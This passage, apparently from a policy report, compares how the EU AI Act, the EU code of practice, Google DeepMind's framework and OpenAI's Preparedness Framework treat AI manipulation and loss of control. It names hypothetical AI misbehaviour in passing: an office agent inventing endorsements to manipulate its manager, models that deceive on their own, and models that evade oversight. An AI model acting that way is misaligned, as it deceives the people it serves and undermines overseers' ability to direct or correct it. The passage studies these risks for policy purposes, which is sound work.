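| EU AI Act | Banned if it causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to | The same ban applies, and the company is responsible |
| EU code of practice | Signatories must assess the risk | Covered as a source of risk, and partly under "loss of control" |
| Google DeepMind's framework | Covered by an exploratory capability level | Covered only indirectly, by a separate level for stealth |
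| OpenAI's framework | Not a tracked category since April 2025 | Not a tracked category since April 2025 |

The 2026 amendments to the AI Act did not change the wording of its ban on manipulative techniques. The European Commission says the ban covers systems that manipulate people "without any human intending them to do so", for instance because they learned manipulation from their training data or from human feedback. The ban doesn't apply to incidental manipulation if the provider has taken appropriate steps to prevent significant harm.

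Releasing a system as free and open-source software doesn't exempt it from the ban. Companies can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The company pays the fine, so the fine changes an agent's incentive only if the company changes how it trains or restricts the agent in response. Jenkins and colleagues add that EU duties apply to roles such as provider and deployer, which don't clearly fit an agent built from several companies' models and tools.

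The ban is also narrow because it requires significant harm. Most of the small manipulations an office agent might succeed at, such as inventing endorsements for a budget request, would probably be legal under this part of the Act, though other laws could apply.

Companies that sign the code of practice must always assess four risks, one of which is harmful manipulation, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. The code defines this as the risk of "enabling" the strategic distortion of beliefs or behaviour by targeting large populations or high-stakes decision-makers. The word "enabling" suggests that a person is using the model to manipulate others, but the code also lists a model's own tendency to manipulate or deceive among the sources of risk that companies should consider. A separate category, "loss of control", covers cases where people can no longer reliably direct,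 modify or shut down a model, and the code lists deception as one possible cause.

The current version of **Google DeepMind's** framework, 3.1, dates from April 2026. A model reaches the capability level for harmful manipulation if it can systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, and this could reasonably lead to additional harm on a severe scale. The company calls the level exploratory and classes it as misuse, meaning that people use the model to cause harm. It recommends only moderate security against theft of such models, partly because it expects the harm to develop slowly enough for society to respond.

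Another part of the framework covers agents that act unasked. It sets a level for models that understand their situation and can evade basic oversight well enough that Google DeepMind can't rule out them significantly undermining human control. An agent could manipulate its manager without reaching that level. But Google DeepMind (2026) does study how often a model uses manipulative techniques, as in its experiments with Gemini 3 Pro.

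Version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, from 15 April 2025, tracks biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. The previous version also tracked persuasion. OpenAI said it removed that category because the framework covers risks that meet a specific definition of severe harm, and persuasion didn't fit the criteria. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* says the company would instead handle persuasion through the Model Spec, limits on using its products for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations into misuse. The limits and investigations mainly address people, so only the Model Spec directly concerns what an agent does unasked.

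Fortune (2025) reported that some critics objected to the removal. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, Mowshowitz accepts that society must deal with many aspects of persuasion, but says OpenAI should still track it. He points to the old framework's most serious level, which described a model able to persuade almost anyone to act against their own interests.

OpenAI's reason fits the evidence so far on AI-run campaigns, few of which have had any visible effect. It fits the old threshold much less well, because a model that reached it could persuade almost anyone to act against their interests and could clearly cause severe harm. Tracking a capability is most useful before it becomes that dangerous. OpenAI's framework no longer requires extra safeguards at any level of persuasive ability.

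OpenAI could still add persuasion back to its safety framework. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that the company was rewriting the framework after Astra neared its critical threshold for cyber capabilities. But hacking prompted the revision, so there is no particular reason to expect persuasion to return.
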